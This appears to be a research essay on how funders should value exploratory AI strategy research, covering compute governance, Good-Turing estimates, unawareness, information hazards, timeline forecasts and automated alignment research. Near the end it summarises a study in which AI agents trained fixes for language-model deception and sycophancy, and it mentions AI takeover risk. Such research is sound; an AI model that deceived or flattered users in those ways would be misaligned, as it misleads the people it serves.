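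Dickens thought that one argument in a recent paper by Philip Trammell was new. Trammell argued that most people value the future too little, so patient donors should compensate by holding on to their money. Carl Shulman replied that people, Hanson in particular, had discussed this since before effective altruism began. Trammell answered that Hanson had said waiting pays if interest rates are positive, or higher than the rate of growth. His own condition was that interest rates reflect the beneficiaries' impatience, meaning their preference for having things sooner just because it is sooner. Cotton-Barratt remembered someone making the same point at a weekend event in about 2014, and Shulman remembered private conversations from 2008 to 2012. Trammell asked them to publish any other insights from that period so that others wouldn't have to rediscover them.

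The idea dates from 1790, 1928, 2011 or the late 2010s, depending on how one defines it. But the published analysis had practical consequences that the private conversations apparently did not. By November 2020, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had produced a research report on setting up a long-term fund.

Two considerations proposed in the discussion had a similar history. One was cluelessness, the worry that an action's unpredictable side effects may outweigh its intended ones. Ben West suggested that Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper had reformulated it in an important way, and Daniel found the basic problem in a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik. The other was the economic effect of running human minds as software, the subject of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Shulman traced the book's biggest ideas to a 1994 essay by Hanson.

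Cotton-Barratt's point about early risks held up better as a new finding. He made it in a 2015 paper, and a participant who had looked into work on the timing of donations hadn't seen it anywhere earlier. Cotton-Barratt thought it was simple enough that several people might have discovered it independently. Nobody mentioned a decision it had changed.

Research gives a funder more options when it brings an idea to her attention in a form she can use, even if somebody else had the idea first, so the date of the idea is the wrong thing for her to measure. By Steele and Stefánsson's test of awareness, if a few people discussed an option at a weekend event in 2014, everybody who wasn't there was still unaware of it. Daniel's bar excludes the gains from making more people aware of such options.

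But not all spreading of ideas is a product of exploratory research. One participant suggested that good communicators could spread ideas, while full-time researchers were probably needed to screen many possible insights for the ones that are both important and correct. A funder could reasonably count a screened and worked-out idea as a find and treat the publicity as a separate expense.

### Compute governance

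Nobody in the 2020 discussion mentioned compute governance, which means influencing how AI develops by controlling the computing power it needs. It is the idea that has since had perhaps the clearest counterpart in government policy. It rests on the consideration that chips are easier to control than software or data, and it adds to the actions a government can take.

*Slowing Moore's Law* presents an early version of the idea with a different purpose. The essay argues that governments could delay the emulation of human brains by regulating the factories that make advanced chips. These factories are so expensive that the industry is extremely concentrated. According to a 2012 presentation the essay cites, 20 manufacturers could make chips at an old standard (130 nanometres) and only five at the newest. The essay doesn't try to show that a delay would be desirable. It credits Berglas with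 informally proposing, between 2009 and 2012, action against hardware progress.

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI policy in general. He argued that hardware is a "tangible point of control" because it is more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor and harder to shield from regulation. He expected two existing tools, export controls and trade policy, to play a significant role. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because researchers could find ways to train AI systems with less computing power.

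The next step was Heim's (2021) *Compute governance and conclusions*, which outlined why compute matters for governing AI. The post belongs to the series *Transformative AI and Compute*, and Heim described its status as somewhere between exploratory and his best guess, after roughly 300 hours of research.

A little over two years later he wrote a much fuller treatment with 18 others. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain that large amounts of compute are detectable, governments can deny people access to chips, compute is easy to quantify, and a few companies dominate key steps in its production. They describe twelve mechanisms a government could use, including an international registry of AI chips and a requirement that cloud providers report large training runs. They also discuss the risks to privacy and of concentrating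 power, and suggest safeguards. They credit Hwang as among the first to point out the importance of compute, though Hwang's account was less detailed.

In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. A year later, an executive order required American companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had yet reached. Both measures came before the 2024 paper, so it can't have caused them, though earlier research might have. The best evidence that it did is the order's provision on foreign customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers had already proposed such a rule to close a possible loophole in the export controls.

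The export controls themselves are harder to credit to AI strategy research. In September 2022 the national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* His argument concerned rivalry between states, and the government might well have made it without any research on making advanced AI safer. Some White House officials had come from a think tank that studied AI and chips, so influence is plausible, but the sequence of events doesn't show how much there was.

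A funder should credit research only with the difference it made. If there was a 0.8 chance that officials would have adopted the same policy at the same time without the research, it counts as a fifth of a find. The funder should also subtract any harm. For example, Sastry and colleagues report worries that the controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, which would weaken the lever the research had identified.

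### Why recent finds are easy to miss

Hwang's paper had been out for more than two years when Daniel asked his question. Cotton-Barratt's account of how ideas spread, given in the 2020 discussion, helps to explain why the paper could go unmentioned. He imagined an idea that starts as a joke. Later, someone takes it seriously but can't explain it to anyone, then persuades a few people in conversation, then publishes a first blog post that many readers find unconvincing. After that, a tenth of the community accepts the idea, someone writes it up better, and it becomes widely recognised. Cotton-Barratt thought the whole process might often take several years. Daniel said he would date an insight to shortly before the first successful conversations.

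Given that definition and delay, any count of recent finds will be too low. Some ideas from 2018 will have reached only a few people by 2020. Daniel cited research on "sleeping beauties", papers that become widely recognised only after decades. An analysis of nearly 25 million publications found them in every field. One example is Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on artificial neural networks.

Hindsight also lowers the count. Daniel called the case for an AI policy field "extremely obvious" unless one held unusual views about how suddenly AI would advance, though he agreed that it had quite dramatically changed how effective altruists used their resources. Once an idea is familiar, it is hard to remember not having it, and a search of old texts will nearly always turn up a similar sentence. Daniel acknowledged that this is normal in any research field and that people had reasonably told him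 his bar might be too high.

Survivorship bias has the opposite effect, because people remember the searches that found something, while a researcher who spends six months looking for a new consideration and finds none will often publish nothing. Some apparent finds also turn out to be mistakes. One of the suggestions Daniel collected was that nanotechnology isn't a major risk to humanity's survival. He wasn't sure that was right, but if it is, part of what people would earlier have counted as a discovery was a mistake, and the correction was the actual discovery.

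### From a record to a probability

If a funder did have a good record of past findings, it could use the Good-Turing estimate to calculate the probability of discovering something new. The method uses the share of observations that are the only one of their kind as the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Good published it in 1953 and credited Turing with the idea.

In an invented example, 20 exploratory projects each report one main idea.

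| Main idea | Projects that reported it |
|---|---|
| Regulate chips | 6 |
| Outside audits | 5 |
| Liability for developers | 3 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 2 |
| Four other ideas | 1 each |

Four of the 20 projects reported an idea that no other project did, so the estimate is 4/20, or 0.2. This makes sense because if any one project had come last, its idea would not have been new unless the other 19 had all missed it. That is true of four of the 20 projects.

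De Morgan's rule, mentioned earlier, gives a very different answer. With 20 observations of eight known kinds, it puts the chance of a new kind at 1/29, or about 0.03. Unlike the Good-Turing estimate, it doesn't depend on how often each idea recurred. If every idea in the table had turned up at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate would be 0, because the projects would seem to be finding the same ideas repeatedly.

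The 0.2 is the overall chance that the next project finds something new, so unlike D(j,t) in the previous section, it already includes the possibility that nothing remains to be found. It does not measure whether a new idea would be any good.

### What breaks the estimate here

The funder has to decide which ideas are the same. If she counts two of the unique ideas as forms of outside audit, only two remain and the estimate falls to 0.1. If she decides instead that the six projects on chips proposed six different policies, ten projects have unique ideas and the estimate rises to 0.5. Both choices are defensible. Sastry and colleagues discuss twelve mechanisms under the heading of compute governance, but a chip registry is a very different policy from a physical limit on how fast chips can exchange data.

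Judges also disagree about what counts as a find, which causes just as much trouble. OscarD (2025) searched *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection, for new arguments that could change what a large longtermist organisation does, and found surprisingly few. To show that the bar was not impossibly high, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?* lists ideas that would have met it, including patient philanthropy. Baumann had ruled that idea out as too old. Two months later, *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* rejected it as unworkable, arguing that within 500 years patient foundations would own between 40 and 100 per cent of society's wealth, which no society would accept.

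The criteria in the December post would exclude almost any intervention. Someone associated with longtermism must have proposed it since 2017, in explicit connection with the term. It must also be promising, actionable, and not something people would want to do anyway for the sake of the near future. Compute governance fails the last condition, because a government worried about next year's cyberattacks might want it too. The post concludes that every proposal its author has found fails at least one condition. This is a fair complaint about how people have promoted longtermism, but an AI strategy funder has no reason to discard a useful option because it also helps people now.

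Good-Turing also assumes that each project draws independently from the same pool of ideas, but researchers read one another's work. If they tend to build on popular ideas, the record will contain many repeats even when plenty of new ideas are within reach. If funders and editors reward originality, researchers may present old ideas as new ones, and the estimate will be too high. Unpublished projects also distort the estimate. If another 40 projects found nothing and never published, the unique ideas would come from four projects in 60, and the estimate would drop from 0.2 to about 0.07.

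Changes in research effort matter most when judging whether ideas are running out. Suppose ten researchers find four new ideas in five years, and 40 researchers find another four in the next five. The annual rate is the same, but each idea took 12.5 researcher-years in the first period and 50 in the second. Aird describes substantial growth in research on these questions during the 2010s, so a steady flow of new ideas over that decade would suggest falling returns. However, nobody has published the number of researcher-years, and much of the early thinking happened in unpaid blog posts and private conversation.

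Finally, some discoveries make others possible. Once someone has noticed that chips are a point of control, people can ask how to count them, how to detect large training runs and which countries would have to cooperate. These questions could not have come up before, so an estimate based on the earlier record would be too low just after the discovery. A commenter on *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?* argued that broad ideas guide action only when combined with further claims about the present world, and wanted more work on those claims. OscarD agreed that new considerations might still be easier to find in empirical research. If so, a record made up mostly of philosophy would be a poor guide to the chance that a study of chip supply chains finds something new.

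### What rate does the record support?

If Baumann's count is right, there were no major new insights in the five years to 2020. If such insights arrive at random at a steady average rate, five years without one would have a probability below 0.05 only if that rate were higher than about 0.6 a year. The record is therefore compatible with any average rate from zero to about three major insights every five years.

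Baumann's count of zero also can't show by itself that discovery has slowed. Suppose the field made three major finds in the 15 years before 2015. At that rate, we would expect one in the next five years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.37. If research effort had meanwhile tripled and finds kept pace with effort, we would expect three, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.05. A count of zero would then be real evidence of falling returns. Whether Baumann's count is informative therefore depends on how much effort grew, which nobody has measured, and on early finds that nobody has dated consistently. OscarD's survey adds little. OscarD thought such collections mainly build academic credibility for a new field, and called the evidence from one of them quite weak.

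Estimating the probability that a single project finds something new also requires the total number of projects attempted, which is unknown. If there were 100, a count of zero major new insights would suggest a probability below about 0.03 per project. A looser standard that counted ten useful options would suggest 0.1. The true total could easily be 30 or 300. The record doesn't support any particular probability, so a funder who uses one should treat it as her own judgement. The histories do support the more modest claim that wholly new major ideas have been rare, but that researchers have several times taken an idea a few people already had and made it usable, sometimes with less than a year of one person's work.

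She has to use the same standard for what counts as a find when she estimates the probability and when she estimates v*, the value of her position after a surprise. Suppose major insights have a 0.01 chance per project and would each be worth 500, while useful options of every kind, including major insights, have a 0.1 chance and are worth 60 on average. A project's expected value is then 5 from major insights alone and 6 from all finds together. If she takes the 0.1 from a generous list of past successes and the 500 from the most famous of them, she will value the same project at 50.

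## Can a new consideration make decisions worse?

A search can find a real and important consideration and still leave the funder worse off. Suppose she estimates that a policy is worth +5, where doing nothing is worth 0. Her estimate leaves out two considerations, one that would subtract 8 and one that would add 6, so the policy's true value is +3 and she is right to support it. If the search finds only the first, her estimate falls to −3 and she wrongly rejects the policy.

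| What she discovers | Her new estimate | Her choice | What she actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +5 | Support | 3 |
| Only the −8 | −3 | Drop | 0 |
| Only the +6 | +11 | Support | 3 |
| Both | +3 | Support | 3 |

Research can't improve her result, because she starts with the right choice. If she finds only the −8 consideration, she drops a good policy and loses 3.

This loss is visible only in hindsight, to someone who knows both considerations. Beforehand, the funder might think that one consideration will move the policy's value by 8 and another by 6, each equally likely to raise or lower it. The policy is then equally likely to be worth 19, 7, 3 or −9. Suppose her researchers find only the larger consideration. If it is favourable, she carries on. If it is unfavourable, her estimate falls to −3 and she drops the policy. In that case she gives up a gain of 3 half the time and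 avoids a loss of 9 the other half. Overall, the research raises her average payoff by 1.5, although a quarter of the time it leads her to drop a good policy. This agrees with the result that free information can't lower an ideal reasoner's expected payoff.

More hidden considerations would make her mistakes more common but wouldn't reduce the average gain from the research. Suppose a hundred others are still undiscovered, each equally likely to add or subtract 8. When she drops the policy after the first unfavourable find, she is wrong about 46 per cent of the time. The research is still worth 1.5, because the other hundred average out to zero. So a funder may have been right to make such decisions even if nearly half of them later turn out to be mistakes.

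Someone could foresee an expected loss only if something else went wrong. Suppose policies of this kind nearly always have one hidden objection that lowers their value by 8 and one hidden benefit that raises it by 6. The funder hires a team of critics who find the objection half the time and never look for benefits. If she takes each objection at face value, she drops half of her good policies and loses 1.5 per policy on average. She could avoid the loss by checking how well earlier objections held up once people had looked for answers to them, or by paying someone to look for overlooked benefits as well.

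### Failing to notice what is missing

More information can make someone do worse on average even when nobody is biased. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis 2015) shows this for an agent who has correct probabilities for everything he is aware of and understands his available actions and their payoffs. It can't happen in the standard model, which assumes full awareness. What the agent becomes aware of depends on what is true, so changes in his awareness are themselves evidence. He misreads this evidence because he can learn from noticing something but not from failing to notice something he has never thought of.

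For example, suppose a funder is deciding whether to support a treaty that limits the training of very large AI systems. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the treaty is sound, a 0.3 chance that it will fail because countries hide data centres, and a 0.3 chance that it will fail because they withdraw, and these probabilities are correct. Supporting the treaty gains 10 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't, so the expected value of supporting it is −2. She declines and gets 0.

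Two analysts are checking the treaty, one for hidden data centres and the other for withdrawals. Neither makes mistakes, and each writes to her only if he finds no problem. She knows about a check only if she receives a letter about it.

| Truth | Letters she receives | Her new probability that the treaty is sound | Result of supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (0.4) | Both | 1 | +10 |
| Hidden data centres (0.3) | "No withdrawal problem" | 0.57 | −10 |
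| Withdrawals (0.3) | "No data centre problem" | 0.57 | −10 |

A single letter rules out one way the treaty could fail, which raises her probability that it is sound from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. That is high enough for her to support it, so she supports it in every case and gets −2 on average. This is 2 less than she would have got without the two letters, even though both were accurate and free.

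If she had known about both analysts, she would have noticed when a letter was missing. She would have concluded from a single letter that the treaty was bound to fail. She would have supported it only after receiving both letters, for an average of 4. So the same letters are worth 4 to someone who knows that both analysts might write and −2 to someone who doesn't.

A funder reading an exploratory report can make the same mistake. If she reads convincing replies to four objections to a plan, she may feel reassured without knowing that the researchers also examined a fifth and couldn't answer it. Researchers can reduce this risk with little effort by listing every question they looked into, including the ones they left open, though the list won't help with questions that nobody thought to ask.

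### Awareness and information as parts of one total

Galanis shows that awareness and information can combine badly. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) considers a case in which their values add up to the decision-maker's total gain. She starts out aware of only one possible state of the world, then becomes aware of all of them, and finally learns which one is true. The value of awareness is her gain from becoming aware of the other states, and the value of information is her gain from learning the true one.

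Suppose advanced AI will arrive either slowly or quickly, with equal probability. A funder who prepares for only one of these gets 100 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. The best plan that works equally well for both yields 70. If a fast arrival has never occurred to her, she prepares for a slow one and gets 50 on average. Once she is aware of both, she chooses the plan that yields 70, so awareness is worth 20 to her. If she can also find out which will happen before she prepares, she gets 100, so that information is worth another 30.

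In general, let y* be what she gets by preparing for the right state alone, and ȳ the yield of the best plan that does equally well in both. Then:

value of awareness = ȳ − y*/2

value of information = y* − ȳ

total = y*/2

The total doesn't contain ȳ, so anything that makes awareness more valuable makes information less valuable by the same amount.

| Yield of the best all-round plan (ȳ) | Value of awareness | Value of information | Total |
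|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In the first row, preparing for one arrival speed means giving up just as much preparation for the other, so learning that a fast arrival is possible doesn't help the funder. She needs a forecast of how likely each speed is. In the last row, one plan works fully for both speeds, so she only needs to know that both are possible. Exploratory research into possible futures is therefore worth most where a plan can cover a new possibility cheaply.

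Quiggin proves the result for any number of states, assuming that the chance of initially being aware of a state equals that state's probability. The total is then the sum of π(1 − π)y* over all states, where π is the state's probability. With ten equally likely states and a y* of 100 in each, the total is 90, so someone who is initially aware of only one state gets 10 on average. In the journal version, Quiggin (2016) describes the total as independent of the choice set "except for scale effects", which here means the size of y*.

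The split also depends on the kind of unawareness. The funder above ignored fast arrival completely. Quiggin also considers someone who doesn't distinguish the two states and looks only at plans that yield the same in both. A funder like this would choose the plan worth 70 from the start, so awareness would be worth nothing and the total would fall to the 30 that information could add. A funder who already favours plans that don't depend on how AI develops has less to gain from hearing about new ways it might develop.

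Exploratory research can be worth more than this fixed total, because Quiggin's result covers new states but holds the available actions fixed. If researchers invented a plan that yielded 150 at either speed, a funder who was aware of both speeds would go from 70 to 150, a gain of 80 compared with the fixed total of 50.

It also concerns becoming aware of every state at once, and partial awareness can do harm. Suppose there are three equally likely futures.

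| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

A funder who knows about only the first future chooses Plan A. When she learns about the second, Plan B seems better, with a total of 12 against 10, so she switches and her true average falls from 6.7 to 4. If she then learned about the third, she would switch back to Plan A. Unlike the loss of 3 in the opening example, this is an expected loss, which someone who knew about all three futures could predict but the funder couldn't.

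### The argument that we cannot tell

The funder who dropped her policy after finding the −8 assumed that everything still undiscovered averaged out to zero. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (a 2025 sequence of posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum), DiGiovanni argues that impartial altruists aren't entitled to that assumption. He uses "impartial altruists" to mean people who judge actions by their total consequences for everyone, however distant.

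*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) proposes replacing a single expected value with a range. An altruist considers every reasonable way of filling in what she doesn't know, and one action counts as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

Suppose the funder's known considerations now put the policy at −3 compared with dropping it, and she can't rule out that the unknown ones add anything from −10 to +15. The total then lies between −13 and +12, so she can't say which choice is better, or that they are equally good. If they were equally good, an extra benefit of 1 would make the policy better, but the range would then be −12 to +13, and she still couldn't say which choice is better.

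DiGiovanni has two main reasons for rejecting zero as the natural estimate. He thinks each discovery should change what we expect of later ones, which would upset any balance. He also thinks the considerations people have found are a biased sample. For example, people may be more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting. Some of these biases may favour a policy and others count against it. In his view nobody has a principled way of weighing them, so assuming they cancel exactly would be as arbitrary as picking any other number.

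He doesn't think this prevents people from making everyday decisions. He accepts that our judgement already allows for surprises when we understand how an action produces its effects, or have often succeeded at something similar. He thinks altruists trying to improve the whole future lack both this understanding and this track record. He also thinks the considerations they have already found have often reversed earlier conclusions.

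DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to any two actions, including funding exploratory research and not funding it. A project might find an objection but miss the answer to it. It might use money that would otherwise have gone to something urgent, or draw later researchers towards a strategy that turns out to be harmful. It might also prevent a disaster. If he is right, nobody can say how these effects on the far future add up, so an impartial altruist can't justify the research by saying it will probably do good overall.

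As DiGiovanni summarises it, Ngo objects that ordinary decisions raise the same difficulties. We never have a complete model of what our actions will do, yet presumably we aren't clueless about all of them. DiGiovanni answers that a decision crosses a principled threshold when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. But a critic can ask how he knows which decisions have crossed it. Nobody has worked through all the ways of filling in the details of an ordinary choice, and the factors that might reverse it are, by definition, not in the model. His answer still seems reasonable for extreme cases. We understand the effects of choosing a lunch better than those of choosing a policy for all future beings, and we have seen the results more often. It is less clear which side of the threshold a ten-year plan for regulating AI falls on.

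### Discovery as an aim in itself

Some people see unawareness as a reason to explore more, and they can argue for this with Bostrom's compass. Suppose a hiker wants to get as far north as possible and plans to walk 10 kilometres. If her route is Θ degrees away from north, she gets 10 × cos Θ kilometres north. At 60 degrees she ends up 5 kilometres north of where she started, but at 120 degrees she ends up 5 kilometres south, and walking further would take her further south.

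On this model, the gain from a correction depends on how far off her direction is and how far she intends to walk. Turning one degree towards north gains her about 150 metres if she is 60 degrees off, but only about 30 metres if she is 10 degrees off. If she were walking 100 kilometres, both gains would be ten times as large. By analogy, if altruists are badly mistaken about what exists and what matters, improving their understanding may do more good than carrying out existing plans more efficiently. For example, a medieval altruist who devoted his life to converting people by force could not have fixed his mistake by becoming more efficient.

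The argument depends on discoveries usually turning people in the right direction. Suppose the hiker is 60 degrees off and each discovery makes her turn 15 degrees, towards north or away from it with equal probability. Her progress becomes either 7.1 or 2.6 kilometres, an average of about 4.8, slightly less than the 5 kilometres she would have made without turning. She gains on average only if at least 54% of her turns are towards north. Sceptics about discovery therefore ask why we should believe that genuine insights outnumber the mistaken ones that people act on.

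Defenders can concede that they have no proof of this over the very long run. They can still argue that only discovery has ever changed what people were unaware of, and that anyone who wants to keep trying to help the future has no better option. The sceptic can reply that this is a reason to explore only for people who have already decided to keep trying.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether our judgement about the far future is even slightly better than chance. According to DiGiovanni, Lewis claims that it is, and that this is enough to compare actions. DiGiovanni accepts that research on near-term forecasting is weak evidence that our judgement is better than chance. But he thinks our intuitions may also reflect systematic errors, and that we don't know how to weigh that possibility against the evidence. To learn more, he suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where crucial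 considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods stay accurate as the rate increases. That would be a useful exploratory project, though nobody could check its results against the far future.

Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument gives a funder no reason to move money from exploratory research to other ways of improving the far future, because those would be just as hard to justify. His argument also doesn't affect her other values. She may still want to protect people alive today from a catastrophe caused by AI, and she can judge research by whether it helps with that.

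DiGiovanni adds that people who reject his argument should act differently depending on where they think it fails. Those who think they may set aside effects they know nothing about should arguably work on near-term causes, and AI strategy research would then have to compete on its near-term benefits. Those who think they should always act on their best guess have to take into account as many strange considerations as possible, which makes finding them more valuable. Those who think the argument doesn't apply to cautious steps, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, should take those steps instead of the more popular interventions. Exploratory research might count as a cautious step, but only if its side effects are small or controllable.

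### Ideas that are dangerous once published

Some side effects are easier to foresee because the danger depends on who learns of the idea. If a researcher discovers a way to evade limits on AI training, regulators could close the gap, but a developer could use the method first. Governments convinced by an argument that advanced AI will decide the balance of power between countries might cooperate, or they might race. People often call such findings information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm as it spreads.

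Good's theorem about free information gives no protection here, because a funder can ignore a dangerous idea but can't make everyone else ignore it.

She can include this risk when she estimates the value of a search. The earlier search for intervention C had a 0.1 chance of a find and was worth 3. Suppose one find in 20 is dangerous, and one dangerous find in five leaks. Each search then has a 0.001 chance of releasing a dangerous idea. If a leak would do 200 units of harm, this risk lowers the search's value by 0.2. The search breaks even at a harm of 3,000, and at 5,000 it loses 5 units of value and isn't worth funding. The answer depends mostly on the tail of the distribution, as it does for the benefits of a search.

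Researchers working separately face the unilateralist's curse, since any one of them can publish. Suppose five people independently discover an idea they shouldn't publish, and each has a 0.2 chance of wrongly thinking they should. If each acts alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If they publish only when at least three of the five agree to, the chance falls to about 0.06. This assumes their mistakes are independent, so they would gain less by consulting people who share the same assumptions.

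Before starting, a researcher can decide who will see the results and who will help her judge whether to release them. If she finds something worrying, she can check whether it is already public, since repeating a well-known idea adds less danger than revealing a new one. If she finds a weakness, she can report it to the people able to fix it and give them time before she publishes, or publish her recommendation without the details that would help an attacker. If she expects the dangerous uses of a line of work to outweigh the good ones, she can choose another question.

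Secrecy also has drawbacks. If only three people know about the consideration that subtracts 8, nobody else can tell them about the one that adds 6. Other researchers may spend months rediscovering the idea and then publish it, not knowing that anyone had decided against publishing. So a researcher with a worrying finding should usually show it to a few well-chosen people, including someone likely to disagree with her, before deciding whether to keep it private.

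### Acting on a single find

Hazardous ideas are the clearest reason to turn down a particular exploratory project, because the harm can happen even if the funder responds sensibly to what she learns. DiGiovanni's argument would remove one justification for all such projects, but it would also remove it for every alternative with the same aim. Quiggin's result doesn't count against exploratory research. Partial discovery and the errors Galanis describes can cause losses, but a funder can often reduce them by changing how she acts on what she finds.

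Often the best change is to wait. In the opening example, where the second consideration was equally likely to add or subtract 6, the unfavourable find of 8 lowered the policy's estimated value to −3. Suppose dropping the policy would be permanent, but she can postpone the decision until researchers have found the second consideration. Half the time they will find that the policy is worth 3, and she will keep it. The other half it will be worth −9, and she will drop it. Her expected result is 1.5, compared with 0 if she drops it immediately, so she should wait if the delay and the extra research together cost less than 1.5.

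If the first find had been favourable, the policy would have been worth either 19 or 7. She would have supported it in both cases, so waiting would have been pointless. She should wait only when something still undiscovered could plausibly reverse her decision and the decision would be hard to undo. If she can restart the policy easily, she can drop it now and keep looking.

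## How do a short horizon and AI research labour change the value?

A new strategy helps only after somebody has adopted it, and it stops helping once the decisions it bears on are over. Suppose a find gains g a year, takes d years to adopt, and has T years left in which it could be useful. Then:

value of a find = g × (T − d)

If the adoption delay d is longer than the horizon T, the find is worth nothing. With a gain of 3 a year and a delay of 2 years, the find is worth 24 over a ten-year horizon and 3 over a three-year horizon. Shortening the horizon by 70 per cent lowers the value by 87.5 per cent, because adoption takes two years in both cases.

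Cutting the delay to one year would raise the value over ten years from 24 to 27, but would double the value over three years, from 3 to 6. A funder who expects a short horizon should therefore favour searches whose results a few well-placed people could use immediately. Ideas that need a new institution may take effect too late. More than four years passed between Hwang's paper on computing power and the first American export controls on AI chips, and it is unclear whether the paper contributed to them. With a four-year delay, the find in the example would be worth 18 over ten years and nothing over three.

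If she is unsure how long the horizon is, she should work out the find's value at each possible horizon and average those values. Suppose one year and twelve years are equally likely. The find is worth 0 if the horizon is one year and 30 if it is twelve, so its expected value is 15. Valuing it at the average horizon of 6.5 years would instead give 13.5.

A short horizon can also make each year more important. If the next few years include the decisions that matter most, such as who controls the first very capable systems, a better strategy gains more per year. The find with a two-year delay would have to gain 24 a year instead of 3 to be worth as much over three years as over ten.

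Sometimes the whole gain depends on one decision. Suppose a find would improve a treaty by 30 if negotiators adopted it in time, and adoption is equally likely to take anything from one to five years. If the negotiation is three years away, the find has an even chance of being adopted in time and is worth 15. If it is two years away, the find is worth 7.5. The length of the horizon after the treaty doesn't change these values.

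*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares how much good people can do if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because an early transition carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Reducing takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario might therefore do only as much good as reducing it by one point in the 2035 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start work immediately could achieve that larger reduction. It thinks funders can do more good in the 2035 scenario, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly.

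Forethought describes the note as rough, and its figures are judgements. But the distinction between people who can act immediately and people who can't matters for exploratory research, which does no good until it finds something and someone adopts it. Forethought also counts extra time to improve strategic understanding as an advantage of longer timelines.

### How much time do forecasters expect?

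The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One method extrapolates how much AI speeds up those engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, estimates a speed-up of 2 times today and 20 times at the milestone, and thinks the amount above 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028. The starting figure is disputed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study but considered that too low, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times in a survey.

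The group also compares events with its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. If progress continues at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, it arrives in early 2028. Another of the forecasters is more cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make the dates later.

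The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate forecasts, is 2047.

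The table shows what some of these dates would imply in October 2026 for a find that gains 3 a year after a two-year delay.

| Forecast | Years left | Value if the find stops helping then | Value if it helps for three more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, mid-2027 | 0.75 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Automated coder, January 2030 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 12.75 |
| AGI, 2039 | about 12 | 30 | 39 |
| AGI, 2050 | about 23 | 63 | 72 |

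The horizon need not end at either milestone. An automated coder would not settle how governments and companies use advanced AI, so a strategy could still help for some time after one arrives. The horizon could also end before AI outperforms the best professionals in every occupation, because AI could take over many decisions from humans before then. The expert panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. In May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model could already do this for tasks of just over three hours.

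A small chance of a long horizon can still be worth a lot. If a funder gives a find a 0.8 chance of no longer helping after mid-2027 and a 0.2 chance of helping until 2050, the find's expected value is 12.6, all of it from the less likely case. That alone doesn't mean she should aim her research at 2050. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an EA Forum post, expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if timelines turn out longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would hold up less well if they turn out shorter.

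### Do AI systems make searching cheap?

AI agents can do research on problems where a computer can quickly score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to fix, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each fault had three to five benchmarks (standard tests). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. A method's score combined its progress on all the benchmarks, and a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero, however much it made on the others.

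For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents hadn't seen. On seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea every time, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

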